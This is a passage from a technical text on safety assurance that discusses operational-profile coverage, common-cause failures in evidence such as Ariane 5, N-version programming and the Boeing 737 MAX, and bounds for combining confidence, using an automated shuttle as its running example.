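Suppose the developers had run the simulator only on dry roads and the field trial only on wet ones. Each dry or wet demand would then have only one supporting item from testing or use, even though the claim as a whole drew on two sources. A fault in the simulator's model of dry roads would go unnoticed, because the field trial would have no dry-road data to compare with it.

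If the assessor has 10% doubt about the dry-road claim and 10% about the wet-road claim, the doubt about the combined claim is 19% if the two are independent and could be as high as 20%, because the combined claim is false if either part is false. If two items of evidence each covered both kinds of road and each left 10% doubt, together they could in the best case reduce the doubt to 1%. Evidence from separate regions makes a broader claim possible but adds doubt, and only evidence about the same region can reduce the doubt there.

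Splitting a claim by region also adds something to prove. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, attach a side claim to each such split to justify how the parts support the whole. For the shuttle, the side claim would be that dry and wet roads together cover the intended use, which is false with ice in the forecast.

### When testing and use have a different mix

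Tests that cover every region can still give a misleading result if the proportions of the regions differ from those in actual use. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, while one who reverses the proportions measures 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, users would see 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs to match this ratio.

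The same idea gives a bound when the tests contain no failures. Let *q*ₖ be the chance that the shuttle fails on a demand in region *k*, and let region *k* make up a share *t*ₖ of the tests and *d*ₖ of the demands in use. The pfd in testing is the sum of *t*ₖ*q*ₖ over all regions, and the pfd in use is the sum of *d*ₖ*q*ₖ. Going from testing to use therefore multiplies each tested region's contribution by *d*ₖ/*t*ₖ, and none can grow by more than the largest of these ratios. An untested region contributes at most its whole share, which happens if the shuttle fails there every time. Adding the two parts gives

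$$\text{pfd}_{\text{use}} \le \max_{\text{tested } k}\left(\frac{d_k}{t_k}\right)\times \text{pfd}_{\text{test}} + \sum_{\text{untested } k} d_k$$

The shuttle's tests were 70% dry and 30% wet. The ratio is 0.60/0.70, or 0.86, for dry roads and 0.35/0.30, or 1.17, for wet ones, and ice adds its full 5%:

$$1.17 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \approx 0.051$$

If the pfd in testing is below 0.001, the pfd in use must be below 0.051, so the 99% confidence also applies to the higher bound. But 0.051 is about fifty times the claimed pfd. Nearly all of that bound comes from ice, and the shortage of wet-road tests adds less than 0.0002. The calculation corrects only the mix of conditions, so it still depends on the simulator's fidelity.

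The proof doesn't fill this gap, because it stops at a friction of 0.4 and a plausible figure for ice is 0.1. With that figure, the braking formula gives

$$d = 8 \times 1 + \frac{8^2}{2 \times 0.1 \times 9.81} \approx 41 \text{ m}$$

If the shuttle detects the obstacle at the shortest distance the proof allows, it has only 20 m to stop. The model behind the proof therefore predicts a collision unless the shuttle detects the obstacle from twice as far away. Some obstacles will be visible from 50 m, so assuming failure on every icy demand is pessimistic, but not absurd.

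A less pessimistic method assumes no prior knowledge of any region. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) estimates the pfd of a region after *t* passed tests as 1/(2 + *t*), so an untested region gets a pfd of one half, and weights these estimates by the operational profile. For the shuttle, the total is about 0.025, of which dry and wet roads contribute less than 0.0005. It should be lower than 0.051 because it is an average over what the assessor thinks possible, not an upper bound, but it is still 25 times the limit in the claim. Haensel and colleagues developed the method for fleets of vehicles that move to a new city, where the profile changes and the manufacturer has to decide which regions need more tests.

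Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that developers can deliberately test failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then weight the outcomes to remove the bias. The shuttle's developers could run half their tests on wet roads and still estimate the pfd for a mostly dry town.

### When nobody knows the mix

The figures of 60%, 35% and 5% are forecasts. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) defines an acceptance criterion that weights every input by its probability within the ODD, but concedes that nobody can know those probabilities perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving. Any failure rate for such a system is therefore an approximation.

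One way to handle this is to replace each share with a range. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, calculate the range from a usage log. If *m* of the *M* logged demands fall in a region, its expected share lies between

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

where *s* is the weight the assessor gives to beliefs held before seeing the log. With *s* = 2, one icy demand in a log of 20 gives a range of 4.5% to 13.6%. The range narrows as the log grows, whether or not the log is representative. The shuttle's field record has 2,000 demands and none on ice, so this formula would put the icy share at no more than 0.1%. The trial simply didn't run in icy weather. A long log from the wrong season gives a narrow range in the wrong place, and weather records would be a better source.

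Tunctürk and colleagues also show how to find out whether the profile is the main source of uncertainty. Their case study was a system of language models that extracts hazard statements for chemicals. With a fixed profile, the gap between the lowest and highest plausible pfd was 0.026. When they let one region's share vary from 5% to 35%, the gap widened to 0.038. Most of the uncertainty came from the test evidence, and a better usage log would have removed less than a third of it. This result depends on the 5% to 35% range, which they chose for illustration.

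Uncertainty about a rare region can do far more damage. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, studied this for reactor protection systems, which respond to many classes of plant incident. The safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that the test mix matches the operational profile, and they derived a classical confidence bound that drops this assumption. If a system has passed all *n*ᵢ tests in class *i*, which makes up a share *p*ᵢ of real demands, then with confidence 1 − α its pfd is at most

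$$\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right) \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Their worked example has 3,000 passes in five classes, with only six (0.2%) in the rarest class. If real use has the same proportions, the 95% bound is about 0.001. If the rarest class could account for another 10% of demands, or 10.2% in all, its ratio of use to testing would be 0.102/0.002, or 51, and the bound would rise to 0.051. (An exact calculation gives 0.040, because the formula is conservative when a class has few tests.) The similarity to the shuttle's figure is a coincidence, but in both cases a class that the testers had treated as negligible turned out to matter. In effect, only about 59 of the 3,000 tests still count, because six tests can make up 10.2% of a set no larger than that.

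Relatively few extra tests are needed to bring the bound back down. Passing another 300 tests in the rarest class lowers it to 0.0022. Passing another 300 in every class, 1,500 in all, keeps it at 0.001 as long as no class's share rises by more than 10 percentage points. Bishop and Povyakalo also checked an older formula for changed profiles on the same example. It gave 0.0021, about a twentieth of the exact bound, so an assessor who relied on it would have been falsely reassured.

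With five classes, the shares can be listed by hand. An operational design domain defined by weather, time of day, road type and traffic has thousands of combinations, and the shares for each attribute alone don't determine the shares of the combinations. If 5% of the shuttle's demands are on icy roads and 40% are in the dark, treating the two as independent gives 2% for dark, icy roads. But ice forms mostly at night, so the real share could be anywhere up to 5%.

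Wiesbrock's probabilistic ODD model addresses this problem. An engineer lists the objects and conditions that can occur, how common each value is, and simple dependencies between them, such as snow falling only in the cold. Algorithms combine these into a Bayesian network, a graph that gives the probability of every combination. Testers can draw new test cases from the model or use it to reinterpret old ones. To reinterpret old tests, they assign each test to a region and weight its result by the region's probability in the model divided by the region's share of the tests. This works only if the old tests include every region that occurs in use, and testers must recalculate the statistical significance afterwards.

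Wiesbrock demonstrates the model on automatic trains, with tracks, signals, road crossings and weather, but many of the probabilities are placeholders. A detailed trial on a real AI system and a comparison with conventional testing have yet to be done. The model does already give the operator and the assessor a description of the intended use that both can read and dispute before anyone runs a test.

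### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the independent Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, traces the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The rocket measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system. The system had two units, one active and one on standby, with practically the same design as on Ariane 4. Part of their software aligned the measuring platform before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it still ran for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that the launch team could resume the countdown after a late halt without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't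 need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value became too large to convert, and the standby unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any software error. The active unit did the same a twentieth of a second later because it ran identical software. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned so sharply that air pressure tore the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

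The developers had looked for this kind of error. They identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

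A coverage map would have shown that no evidence covered the real software on the Ariane 5 trajectory, although every item seemed to support the claim that the system would work. The real software had flown on Ariane 4, but on a slower trajectory. Tests of the unit by itself had exposed it to harsher conditions than Ariane 5 was expected to produce, but not to the new trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight had used the new trajectory, but with a software stand-in for the unit. The project team had planned to connect the real units to those simulations. It dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered the units fully qualified already. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure.

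The Ariane 4 record was accurate, but more Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the conversion error. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Such a figure measures how often a fault causes failures under a particular kind of use. The conversion error, for example, occurred on Ariane 5's first flight but never on Ariane 4.

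Choosing the wrong attribute for the map could also have hidden the gap. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each segment of the program runs in the new use. The alignment code ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off on both rockets, so comparing how often it ran would have shown little change, even though the numbers passing through it had changed.

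The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended adding trajectory data to specifications and test requirements, and testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible. It also asked reviewers to identify the assumptions about input values in the code and its supporting documents, and to check them against the restrictions on each unit's use. The specification for the inertial reference system listed no such restrictions. The board thought a mandatory list would have exposed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory.

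### Dealing with a gap

An operator can handle an untested region without more tests by assuming that every demand there fails and checking whether the claim still holds. This works only for very rare conditions. For a pfd claim of 0.001, the untested regions together must make up less than one demand in a thousand, and failures in the tested regions must fit within the remainder. Ice, at one demand in twenty, is far too common. The operator would have to weaken the claim to about 0.051, or roughly one failure in 20 demands, which no regulator is likely to accept for a vehicle that must stop for pedestrians. For rare regions, a few tests may be better than the worst-case assumption. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that giving each of 50 rare classes at least five tests would add no more than 250 to the 4,600 needed anyway. With that minimum, the bound holds as long as none of those classes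 exceeds about 0.1% of demands.

Another option is to restrict the use. Burton expects that many machine-learning systems will need narrower operating conditions, or will have to be unavailable at times, before a convincing argument is possible. If the shuttle stays in the depot when the roads are icy, the remaining demands are 63% dry and 37% wet, and the bound falls to 0.0012. This is still slightly too high to support the claim, because wet roads now make up a larger share of use than of testing. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, about 320 more passes on wet roads would lower the bound enough.

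The restriction leaves passengers without a service on winter mornings, and it also has to work. If it prevents only nine in ten icy demands, the bound is 0.0065, more than six times the claim. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) regards some exits from the ODD as inevitable in open traffic, and its example argument for driverless trucks includes a separate claim that leaving the ODD does not create unreasonable risk. An acceptance criterion like Burton's can miss this problem because it counts only inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions. A shuttle that is not supposed to drive on ice could meet the criterion and still slide into someone. Burton therefore requires a separate argument that the assumptions hold in operation.

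The developers could also test in the conditions that the evidence does not cover. To support the original claim for year-round use, the same formula requires about 230 passes on ice and another 230 on wet roads, a tenth of the testing already done. The main obstacle is that the simulator has no ice, so the team would have to build and validate an icy road surface or hire a test track in winter. Ariane's engineers faced a similar choice between an accurate but expensive test rig and a cheaper one, and used neither. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board thought a less accurate simulation containing the real unit would clearly have been better.

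The shuttle would also have to pass the 230 icy tests, and with a stopping distance of 41 m it probably wouldn't. At 4.7 m/s (17 km/h), it could stop on ice in about 16 m and keep the same 3.8 m to spare. The developers could extend the proof to that speed and friction with little effort, but the shuttle would then need a way to recognise ice before it brakes. The tests would have to cover that ability too, with the shuttle approaching each icy stretch at full speed and no one telling it to slow down.

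## Finding the assumptions and causes that the evidence shares

A proof, simulator tests and a field record all support the safety argument for the shuttle on the dry and wet roads of its trial route. If one mistake could undermine all three, that support is much weaker than it looks. The assessor can start looking for such mistakes in the records the developers have already filled in.

### Building the table

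The assessor copies the assumptions from every record into one list, gives each item of evidence a column, and marks which items rely on which assumption. Some entries need rewording first, because two teams rarely describe the same assumption in the same words. It also helps to trace each number and definition to its origin. For example, the verification engineer took the proof's detection distance of 20 m from a sensor model, a program that predicts what the shuttle's camera picks up at each distance. The simulator uses the same program to generate its camera images, but neither record mentions this.

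For each shared assumption, the assessor then asks whether the evidence would still look good if the assumption were false and the shuttle unsafe.

| Assumption | Proof | Simulator tests | Field record | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The written requirement describes every obstacle that matters | Yes | Yes | No | The proof still goes through, and the oracle marks some collisions as passes |
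| The sensor model gives the right detection distance | Yes | Yes | No | The real shuttle sees obstacles too late, but the proof and the test results stay the same |
| The shuttle detects every obstacle in its path | Yes | No | Yes | The proof does not apply, and the logger counts no demand |
| The mix of demands matches future use | No | Yes | Yes | Both contain too few of the demands that cause trouble |
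| Pedestrians never jump clear | Yes | Yes | No | The shuttle is safer than the evidence suggests |
| The code matches the braking model | Yes | No | No | The proof misleads, but simulated runs may fail |

The requirement and the sensor model matter most because the proof and the simulator tests both depend on them, and the assessor was tempted to multiply the doubts about those two items of evidence. Detection is a problem for all three items. Even the simulator tests check it only with images from the sensor model. The assessor could easily overlook this shared problem when reading the records one at a time.

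The assumption about pedestrians is shared but harmless, because an error in it makes the shuttle look worse than it is. Only the proof relies on the assumption about the code, and the simulator can check that assumption because it runs the real program. A second item of evidence is most useful when, as here, it tests an assumption that the first relies on.

### Kinds of shared cause

Assumptions are only part of what items can share. The assessor should also compare the data, tools and people behind them, using these groups as a checklist:

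| What the items share | How it could mislead more than one of them |
|---|---|
| Specification | The requirement's definition of an obstacle passes into both the proof and the test oracle |
| Data and labels | The developers train the detection software and build the test scenes from the same recordings, so a pushchair with the wrong label is wrong in both |
| Simulator | Engineers tune the braking software in the same simulator that later tests it, so it learns to exploit the simulator's errors |
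| Tools | The proof and the simulator read friction values from one road-survey file, in which a conversion script has introduced an error |
| People | One engineer explains to both teams what an ambiguous sentence in the requirement means |
| Conditions in the world | Low winter sun blinds the camera and also the attendant, so the shuttle misses an obstacle and nobody logs a near miss |

### Parts that fail together and evidence that misleads together

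Suppose the shuttle has a second sensor, a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If thick fog blinds both the camera and the lidar, two components fail together. This raises the shuttle's pfd, and enough driving in fog would reveal the problem. By contrast, if the proof and the tests are both misleading, the pfd stays the same, but the assessor has too much confidence in the shuttle.

Dependence between components and dependence between items of evidence need separate checks. A shuttle whose sensors never fail together can still have a proof and a test oracle based on the same faulty requirement. There can also be two independent arguments that a shuttle's only sensor is good enough.

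Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, apply the mathematics of redundant components to arguments. They call two arguments independent if an assessor can simply multiply the doubts about each. They think real arguments seldom meet this standard, partly because a poor understanding of the problem can weaken both arguments, and no table of assumptions would show this. For example, a team that discovers its tests did not represent real use has learned that it does not understand the problem well. Its formal specification is then more likely to contain an error too, even if the specification and the tests share no document or tool.

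Some dependence is useful, because a failed test can expose a bad proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that one failure is enough to refute a proof that the software has no faults of the type that caused it. The dangerous errors are those that leave both the proof and the test results looking sound.

Most of the hard evidence on whether people who work separately make different mistakes comes from software, where engineers can run two programs on the same million inputs and count how often both fail. Nobody can do this with safety arguments, because developers usually write only one per system.

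### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. Early arguments for this method assumed that separately written versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

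They gave the same requirements for a small anti-missile program to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program takes a set of radar points, checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

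Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Using two universities did not prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million test inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, they would probably not have failed together on any input.

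About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the experiment required. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone, or that debugging and testing might remove the one-off mistakes and leave the common ones. They did not blame the requirements, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. If testing does leave the common mistakes, it makes programs more reliable but also makes their remaining failures more alike.

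The result was controversial, and Knight and Leveson later defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment used a single problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they warned in the original paper that the result may not extend to other software. Inexperience can't fully explain the shared faults, though, because the program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of them.

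Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Even among pairs written in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 out of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs had drawn a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

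Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, lowering the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which two better ones could outvote. But voting could not remove the shared fault. The worst groups failed 419 times, which is also the number of joint failures within each of the three languages.

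Ron and colleagues traced some of the other failures to an ambiguity about angles in the requirements document, which Knight and Leveson had considered sound. One investigator may therefore classify a common cause under "people" and another under "specification". Listing the cause matters more to the assessor than which group it is in.

### Why separate work is not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows how programmers who never communicate can write programs that fail together. Its model starts from all the versions that a population of programmers might write. For each demand *x*, θ(*x*) is the fraction of those versions that fail on it, which measures how difficult the demand is.

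A version picked at random fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*), and so does another version picked separately. For that particular demand, the two failures are independent, so both versions fail with probability θ(*x*)². But nobody knows in advance which demand will arrive. To get the overall chance of a joint failure, one has to average θ(*x*)² over the operational profile. By the definition of variance, this average is

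$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Simple multiplication gives the squared mean, (*E*[θ])², and omits the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one demand to another. A variance cannot be negative, so multiplication never overstates the risk in this model. It gives the right answer only if all demands that can arise are equally difficult.

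Suppose two teams each write detection software for the shuttle. Each program fails with probability 0.1 on the same 1% of demands, say those with low sun behind the obstacle, and never fails on the rest.

- Average chance that one program fails: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001
- Chance that both fail, by multiplication: 0.001² = 0.000001
- True chance that both fail: 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

The true probability that both programs fail on the same demand is 100 times the figure from multiplication. If the first program has failed, the sun must have been low, so the second program's chance of failing on that demand is 0.1 instead of 0.001. The failures are correlated because both teams found the same demands difficult, even though they did not copy each other or share any code.

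The result depends on the two programs coming from the same population, so that the same demands are hard for both. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. The extra term is then the covariance between two measures of difficulty, which can be smaller than the variance, or even negative if the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. For example, low sun affects a lidar less than a camera, so a camera-based program might be better paired with a lidar-based program than with another camera-based one.

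Testing is a poor way to prove independence when failures are rare. If two programs each have a probability of failure on demand of 0.0001, independence would mean that both fail on one demand in 100 million. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure. That many tests would demonstrate the pair's reliability directly, so the developer would not need to assume independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion about systems that must almost never fail, and found the subjective arguments for independence too weak to replace testing.

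Bloomfield and Littlewood expect evidence to behave in a similar way, with systems that are easy or hard to understand taking the place of easy and hard demands. A braking requirement is fairly simple to write down for a vehicle on rails, but harder for a shuttle among pedestrians. The difficulties of the shuttle's requirement affect both the engineer who writes the formal specification and the one who writes the test oracle, even if they work in different companies.

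### Measurements that agreed and were wrong

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that the published error estimates for measurements of quantities such as the speed of light had consistently been too small. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% turned out to lie outside a range that should have missed only 2%. This happened even though physicists have strong reasons to check each other's work and rival laboratories measure the same quantities with different equipment.

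The 2002 reprint of *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* describes two errors that bear on safety evidence. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was wrong by 0.6%, three times the standard deviation, because he relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. The shuttle's 20 m detection distance is also a value taken from elsewhere. The second error involved six measurements of a quantity in particle physics, made before 1973, that agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explained the difference.

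Much of the study concerns the error ranges of individual measurements, so it does not show how strongly two laboratories' errors depend on each other. The six measurements show, however, that results can agree despite a large error whose cause nobody can identify. Bloomfield and Littlewood found the study chastening because few engineers would claim to understand their systems as well as physicists understand theirs.

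### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a sensor gave far too high a reading for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the flight-control software MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, examines how Boeing assessed this hazard during the design.

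Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, counter it at once with their normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure. It therefore rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and this rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements were.

Boeing also tested the hazard on pilots in a flight simulator. The engineers made the simulated stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail, move as MCAS would have moved it, but they did not simulate the sensor error behind the movement. In flight, the same error also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The simulator pilots therefore faced the nose-down movement without the other alarms that the accident crews had to deal with at the same time.

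The sensor error was a common cause within the aircraft, since it produced both the dangerous movement and the distracting alarms. The written assessment and the simulator tests shared a gap because both treated the movement separately from its cause. However well pilots did, more tests of this kind would not have shown how a crew would respond to the real failure. The NTSB found that the crews on the two accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight just before the first crash, responded differently from each other and from what Boeing had assumed. It did not attribute these differences to the alarms alone, noting that design, training and experience also affect how pilots react.

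The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the assessment separately and approved it with the assumption still in place. Boeing used the same assumption for all its models, and it was consistent with FAA guidance, so a reviewer working from that guidance would have had little reason to object. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers of other airliners to check their assessments for the same weakness, and that it develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

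The shuttle's developers could make a similar mistake if they time how quickly the attendant presses the stop button after a test alarm on an empty street, then use that time in the safety analysis. Both the test and the analysis would omit the crowd, the shouting and the other warning lights of a real emergency.

### Searching for defeaters

A table of assumptions contains only those that somebody has thought of. To extend it, assessors look for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, an item of evidence or a step of reasoning may be wrong. For the shuttle, one defeater is "unless the requirement leaves out a kind of obstacle", which affects two items of evidence at once.

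To find shared defeaters, the assessor can ask the developers to imagine that the shuttle has hit someone on an ordinary dry road, while the proof checker still accepts the proof and all 4,602 simulated demands still count as passes. The developers then suggest what could explain all three. The assessor can also ask the verification engineer and the test team, separately, which parts of the requirement they found hardest. The students in the Knight and Leveson experiment gave surprisingly similar answers to that question. Parts that both the engineer and the test team name are good places to look first.

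Language models can help with the search. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) tested GPT-3.5, now several generations old, on two assurance cases for which human analysts had already listed defeaters. One concerned the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other a small drone's battery. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, with no further information about the system. Its answers fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third.

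The 17 that it missed tended to challenge an assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim concerned the loss of a 10 MHz signal in the collider's protection system. An analyst had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might be mistaken for it, but the model's output contained no challenge to that choice. This is a serious weakness in a search for shared causes, because an unquestioned assumption is likely to underlie several items of evidence. Newer models may well do better, but the test would have to confirm that.

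The model also generated five plausible defeaters that were missing from the battery list. They included external interference that a drone would have to keep dodging, such as bird attacks, which do happen. Some of its other output, such as budget constraints, was redundant or far-fetched, so a person still had to sort through it.

Gohar and Lutz measured the model against a list made by people, so the match rates don't account for defeaters that both the people and the model overlooked. Searching one claim at a time also makes it hard to notice that two claims rest on the same assumption. For the shuttle, the assessor could give the model the records for the proof and the simulator tests together and ask what would make both wrong. Relying on a single model, or on one related to the model that wrote the software, would be unwise because language models also tend to make the same errors.

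The search needs its own record, whatever the method. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that teams often search for defeaters ad hoc and document the results poorly. They propose a standard card with 16 criteria, including who found the defeater and how, what it assumes, where it applies, what risk remains after any fix, and what should prompt another review. They have applied the cards to two systems but have not yet studied how well other teams can use them.

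A card for the person lying on the road would list the proof and the simulator tests as affected, and any change to the requirement as a reason to reopen the card. The assessor should also keep cards for rejected defeaters, with the reason for rejecting them. The value of a search that finds nothing depends on whether it could have found something, so the record should also state who searched, what material they had and how long they spent. If a two-hour search with the developers who wrote the requirement finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the requirement is complete.

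## Combining confidence when the dependence is unknown

After the search for shared causes, the shuttle's assessor knows that the proof and the simulator tests both rely on the written requirement and the sensor model. The assessor can only guess how dependent this makes their errors, but can still calculate the highest and lowest values the combined confidence could take. Sometimes that range is narrow enough for a decision.

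### All of the subclaims, or any of the legs

The right calculation depends on how the items relate to the claim. To stop in time, the shuttle must detect the obstacle and then brake hard enough. If either subclaim is false, so is the claim, so each further subclaim adds doubt. The proof and the simulator tests, by contrast, both support the claim that the pfd is below 0.001. If one is misleading, the other may still be sound, so a second leg can reduce the doubt.

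Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how much this matters, using confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%. If these belong to three subclaims that must all hold, the assessor can count on only 55% confidence in the parent claim. If they belong to three independent legs that support the same claim, the confidence in that claim is 99.7%. The doubt is 150 times greater in the first case.

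Assurance-case diagrams can hide the difference between subclaims that must all hold and sources that support one claim, since both appear as several boxes under one claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method treated every such group as subclaims that must all hold. The calculated confidence fell at each level of the diagram and was always very low at the top, so they no longer recommend the method for general use. Their new method starts with the reason a step has several subclaims. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, using "conjunction" when all the subclaims must hold and "fusion" when several sources support one claim.

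### Bounds that hold under any dependence

When all the subclaims must hold, the parent claim is false if at least one of them is false. The chance of this can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts, and it can't be smaller than the largest of them. With *d*ᵢ for the doubt about subclaim *i*,

$$\max_i d_i \;\le\; \text{doubt that all hold} \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \sum_i d_i\right)$$

The upper limit is called the sum of doubts. Suppose the assessor has 5% doubt about detection and 10% about braking. The doubt about the parent claim is then between 10% and 15%. If the two subclaims are independent, confidence in the parent claim is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, which leaves 14.5% doubt. The upper limit, which does not assume independence, is only half a percentage point higher.

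It costs far more when several legs support the same claim. Let *d*ᵢ now be the probability that leg *i* misleads. The argument fails only if all *n* legs mislead, and the probability of that lies within these limits:

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_i d_i-(n-1)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all legs mislead}) \;\le\; \min_i d_i$$

Both pairs of limits are Fréchet bounds, which hold under any dependence. If the legs are independent, the probability that both fail is the product of the doubts. For the shuttle, with 10% doubt about each leg, that product is 1%, but the bounds allow anything from zero to 10%. Without evidence about the dependence, the assessor can therefore guarantee only 90% confidence, which either leg provides by itself.

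The guarantee also requires the assessor to judge each doubt using all the evidence. If the verification engineer's notes give a reason to distrust the simulator, the assessor must lower the 90% for the tests before applying the bound. Copying two confidence levels from teams that never saw each other's results doesn't meet this condition.

Doubt about a leg can arise because someone produced the evidence incorrectly or because even correct evidence would prove little. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) estimates the two separately. In its example, an assessor is 90% confident that engineers ran and recorded the tests of a complex algorithm correctly, but gives the tests only 17% weight as support for the algorithm's correctness. A proof of the algorithm would settle the matter if it were right, but no expert has checked it, so it gets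 50%. The tests contribute 0.90 × 0.17, or about 15%, and the proof contributes 50%. Multiplying the remaining doubts, 0.85 × 0.50, leaves about 42% doubt, so the combined confidence is about 58%. An expert review of the proof would clearly help more than further tests. This version of the product of doubts, called noisy-OR, is also correct only if the legs are independent.

### When more evidence seems to lower confidence

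Bloomfield and Rushby's main example concerns software that must contain no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging code that a fault could activate. Testing gives 95% confidence that there is none, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the doubts of 5% and 10% are independent, their product is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Without that assumption, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 95%, the confidence from testing alone.

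They then add a sideclaim that the two legs are adequately diverse and independent, and suppose that the assessor has 90% confidence in it. Their method multiplies the two numbers:

0.995 × 0.90 ≈ 0.895

The result, 89.5%, is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Taken literally, it implies that the assessor could gain confidence by discarding the static analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low, but in their calculation it lowers overall confidence.

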